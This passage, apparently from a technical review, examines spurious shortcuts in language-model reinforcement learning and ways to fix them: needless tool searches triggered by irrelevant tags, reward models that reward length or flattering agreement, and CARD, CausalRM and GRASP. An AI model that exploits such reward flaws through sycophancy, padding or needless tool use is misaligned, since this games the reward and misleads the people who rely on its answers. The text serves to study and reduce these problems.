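| Gap on school maths | 9.5 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

The gap nearly vanishes between 80% and 70%, whereas SVEA's return on the cart task fell steadily as the correlation grew stronger. At 50% the tag carries no information about the question type, so the 2.1-point gap there gives a rough idea of the noise. The gaps at 80% and above are clearly larger. However, every result comes from a single random seed, and another seed might move the threshold.

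Training also lasted only 30 steps of 64 questions, or about two passes through the data. Longer training might teach the model a weaker correlation or weaken a strong one. The researchers tested only one model, so the threshold might not apply to larger ones.

### Why a correct answer hides the fault

In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure. In the language model, the shortcut survived even when a fifth of the tagged questions contradicted it. One likely reason is that an agent that runs past the coin loses its reward, while a language model can search needlessly, ignore the results and still answer correctly. A reward that depends only on the final answer therefore barely penalises needless searches. On school maths, the web-index label increased searches by 39.2 points but lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points.

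The fault can reduce accuracy. The answer-format tag lowered the trained model's accuracy by 8.6 points on hard maths and 11.8 on school maths, compared with 3.6 and 1.0 points for the untrained model.

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) found needless tool calls without planting any tag. These calls became more common as training that rewarded correct answers went on. When the researchers also rewarded efficient tool use, needless calls fell by 66.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter one, without loss of accuracy. This supports the claim that outcome rewards do not discourage needless calls, but the researchers did not test whether irrelevant cues trigger them.

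The remedy in *Spurious Tool Use* is a penalty for each needless call. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, receives the question, the name of the tool and what the model typed into it. It then judges whether a competent model could have answered correctly without the tool. If $n$ calls were needless, the total reward is

$$r = r_{\text{answer}}-0.5\,n.$$

A correct answer therefore earns a reward of 1 with no needless searches, 0.5 after one and 0 after two. Models trained with this penalty searched on at most 0.3% of mathematical questions, with or without the tag. Their accuracy was similar to that of models trained without tags.

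The penalty can be applied without knowing about the tag, which is a major advantage over removing the tag from the prompts. But it could also work by discouraging searches in general. The published results with the penalty cover only mathematical questions, so they do not show whether the model still searched when a factual question required it. The judge could also make mistakes.

### Reward models that favour length or agreement

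Many tasks have no answer that a program can check. For these, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. If $r(x,y)$ is its score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the usual training method assumes that

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

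where $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability. The language model then trains to produce answers with high scores.

If the preferred answers in the data also tend to be longer, or to agree with the user, the reward model may learn to give higher scores for length or agreement. This is a more serious problem than the one in the cart task, where the reward was correct and some episodes contradicted the colour rule. Here the reward itself is wrong, so further training with it makes the language model's answers worse.

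One remedy is to list the suspected features and penalise the reward model for relying on them. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, penalise the squared correlation between the reward model's scores and each listed feature, among other terms. This can handle several shortcuts at once, but someone has to identify them first. The penalty can also remove a legitimate correlation, because if better answers really are somewhat longer, accurate scores have to correlate with length.

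In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) strengthen a signal that should matter, namely how well an answer fits its prompt. They train a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the answer, and use the decoder's error to adjust the reward model's training. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 83.22% to 86.83%. The decoder's error was lower for the original answer than for a stylistic rewrite up to 87.7% of the time, but the decoder was close to chance at telling preferred answers from rejected ones, so it seems to measure relevance rather than quality.

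### A reward model that receives only part of the code

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARD, the closest counterpart to disentangling an agent's representation. CARD learns a representation of each prompt and answer, splits it into two blocks, and trains the reward model on only one of them.

The theory assumes that hidden variables $Z=(Z_C,Z_S)$ generate the text $T$ through a reversible function, $T=g(Z)$. A label $S$ records the spurious feature, such as whether an answer contains a flattering phrase. $Z_S$ depends on this label, while $Z_C$ is independent of it. Under the main theorem, if a model fits the data and its estimate $\hat Z_C$ is independent of $S$, then $\hat Z_C$ recovers $Z_C$ up to a reversible transformation. So $\hat Z_C$ should contain all the information in $Z_C$ and nothing about $Z_S$.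 The factors within $\hat Z_C$ can still be mixed, but this does not matter if the only aim is to keep $Z_S$ out of the reward model's input.

The theorem also requires that every event that depends on $Z_S$ be more likely under one value of $S$ than another. The proof is by contradiction. If $\hat Z_C$ depended on $Z_S$, some event involving $\hat Z_C$ would be more likely under one value of $S$ than another, so $\hat Z_C$ could not be independent of the label.

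Ng and colleagues say that two values of $S$ can be enough, but a simple example breaks this requirement. Suppose $Z_S$ is a single number, normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean is 0 without the flattering phrase and 1 with it. It lies between 0 and 1 about 34% of the time in both cases. The conclusion can fail too, because the distance of $Z_S$ from 0.5 has the same distribution with and without the phrase. $\hat Z_C$ could therefore contain this distance and still be independent of $S$. The reward model would then get some information about $Z_S$ from $\hat Z_C$, but none about whether the phrase was present.

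Another difficulty is that CARD requires unconditional independence, like the mutual information (MI) penalty that Funke and colleagues criticised. If answer quality and the spurious feature share information in the training data, $\hat Z_C$ must lose at least that much information about quality.

Ng and colleagues also prove a result for the case where nobody can label the spurious feature but several people have rated the answers. The result assumes that each person's rating is a weighted sum of some of the hidden variables. The method looks for the variables that everyone's ratings depend on. This works if all raters care about every genuine aspect of quality and share no spurious preference. If they all like longer answers, the method will treat length as part of quality. The experiments cover only the case where the spurious feature is labelled.

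### How CARD trains, and what it achieved

CARD first trains a variational autoencoder with two older language models, BERT as part of the encoder and GPT-2 as part of the decoder. It minimises

$$-\mathbb E\big[\log p(T\mid\hat Z)\big]+\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(\hat Z\mid T)\,\|\,p(\hat Z\mid S)\big)+\lambda\,\text{HSIC}(\hat Z_C,S).$$

The first two terms are those of a β-VAE, except that the prior depends on $S$ and lets the components depend on one another. This avoids the independent prior that favoured entangled codes in the image experiments. The last term uses HSIC, a measure of dependence, to keep $\hat Z_C$ independent of the label. A small network then learns to predict human preferences from $\hat Z_C$ alone.

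On artificial data with known hidden variables, the true and learned versions of $Z_C$ predicted each other with an average $R^2$ of 0.83 (1 would be perfect), so recovery was good but incomplete.

The first text experiment used questions in which the user suggests an answer. When the suggestion was correct, the researchers added "Yes, you are right" to the preferred answer with probability 0.8. When it was wrong, they added the phrase to the rejected answer with probability 0.2. They changed these probabilities at test, which reversed the correlation in the most extreme case. If correct and incorrect suggestions were equally common in training, the phrase appeared in 40% of the correct answers and 10% of the incorrect ones, and the mutual information between the phrase and correctness was only 0.09 bits. Requiring independence therefore did little harm.

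The second experiment used shoe reviews. In training, positive reviews were about colour and negative ones about size, and the test sets ranged from this pattern to its reverse. The reward model had to score the correct description of each review, as positive or negative, above the incorrect one. The table shows each method's lowest accuracy across the test sets, averaged over eight trials. CRM is an earlier method that penalises the reward model when its reward depends on the labelled feature.

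| Reward model | Flattering phrase | Colour or size |
|---|---|---|
| CARD | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| CRM | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

CARD was clearly the most robust, but 0.60 and 0.63 are low accuracies for a choice between two answers. In the first experiment, CARD stayed within 0.05 of a reward model trained without the added phrases, so even that model must have been fairly inaccurate on some test sets.

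In an ablation on the shoe reviews, most of the gain in worst-case accuracy came from replacing BERT's output with the autoencoder's code, not from removing the spurious block. The ordinary reward model, which used BERT's output directly, scored 0.31. A reward model trained on the whole code scored 0.55, compared with 0.60 for one trained on $\hat Z_C$ and 0.53 for one trained on $\hat Z_S$ alone. Removing the spurious block had a larger effect on a separate measure of bias, which fell from 0.42 to 0.15 (zero means no bias).

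Ng and colleagues did not use these reward models to train a language model, so their results do not show whether the bias would stay removed during reinforcement learning.

### Factored reward models after reinforcement learning

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained language models against CausalRM, a reward model that splits its representation into two blocks and predicts the reward from only one. Nobody has to label the spurious feature. An adversary tries to predict human preferences from the other block, and the encoder is trained to prevent this. Other losses limit how much information each block holds and require the two blocks together to reconstruct the original representation.

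The researchers used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on math problems. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers, averaged over three runs. GoalRM is an earlier method that also changes the reward model's representation.

| Reward model used in training | Familiar problem sets | Other problem sets |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 66.9 | 80.0 |
| Standard | 67.8 | 83.1 |
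| GoalRM | 72.5 | 88.5 |
| CausalRM | 74.0 | 89.6 |

CausalRM beats the standard reward model by more than six points in both columns, but it beats GoalRM by only 1.5 and 1.1 points. In open-ended dialogue, another language model judged the answers. On familiar prompts, it rated the CausalRM policy's answer better 54.8% of the time and the standard policy's answer better 12.1% of the time. The rest were ties.

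Yang and colleagues also planted a correlation in the training data, where a stock opening phrase appeared in 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both. Training on this data instead of clean data lowered the standard reward model's accuracy on familiar test sets by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7. CausalRM's scores also varied less with answer length than those of two methods given explicit length information.

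It is unclear why the method works so well, because its losses do not distinguish spurious features from genuine ones. If the opening phrase predicts human preferences in training, the adversary can use it, so training pushes the encoder to move it out of the non-causal block. The reconstruction loss then favours keeping it in the other block, which determines the reward. Limiting the information in that block may help, but the phrase is still useful for predicting preferences in training. The carts' colour passed as relevant because of the same problem.

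In ablations, removing the adversary lowered the reward model's accuracy by 3.1 points on familiar mathematical problems and 4.1 points on others. The ablations did not test policies trained with these reward models. The closest comparison after PPO is with InfoRM, an earlier method that does not divide the code. Its policy fell to 48.0% on familiar problems, largely because many answers did not give the final result in the required format. The policy results therefore do not isolate the benefit of dividing the code.

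### Finding the spurious factor in the weights

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, GRASP, which includes a way to tell the spurious factor from the task. It relies on the assumption that the spurious factor changes a model's weights in the same way in every training example, while a varied task changes them in many ways. The dominant pattern in the overall weight change should then come from the spurious factor.

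GRASP fine-tunes the model once in the ordinary way and finds this pattern, $uv^\top$, in each matrix of weights it changed. It then discards the result and repeats the training, removing the pattern from every gradient $g$:

$$g\leftarrow g-\langle g,uv^\top\rangle\,uv^\top.$$

CARD withholds the spurious block from the reward model, whereas GRASP preserves the model's existing knowledge and prevents it from relying on the spurious factor more than before. In one test, a 32-billion-parameter model trained to write insecure code also began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. GRASP reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.0%, and the model scored 92.3 on the coding task, compared with 93.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. In a test on financial advice from Reddit, GRASP reduced an unintended political shift by more than half but did not remove it.

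These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. If the task itself produces the dominant pattern, GRASP would block the task instead of the shortcut.

### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Even a successful correction to a reward model can have side effects. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from the reward model's score. They tested three penalty strengths, including zero, with four seeds each. As the penalty increased, the average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), as intended. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change.

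Without the length penalty, confidence and factual accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. A plausible explanation is that the penalty discourages caveats because they make answers longer. Reward models also tend to score confident answers highly.

A fixed set of test answers can miss this problem. Training changes which answers the model produces, and if $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, the best policy for a reward $r$ is

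$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ limits how far the policy can move from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same correction to the same reward model can succeed with one starting model and make answers worse with another. All scores on the fixed test set are identical in the two cases, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. To tell the outcomes apart, researchers have to train policies with the original and corrected rewards, then compare both the quality of the answers and the features that the correction did not target. None of the 30 published works on reducing bias that they surveyed reports all this evidence.

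CARD's results come only from fixed test sets, so they cannot rule out such a substitution. The evidence for CausalRM is better because Yang and colleagues measured the accuracy of the trained policies. But their tests of length and the opening phrase used fixed answers, so those tests do not show whether the policies learned to exploit some other feature of the reward.
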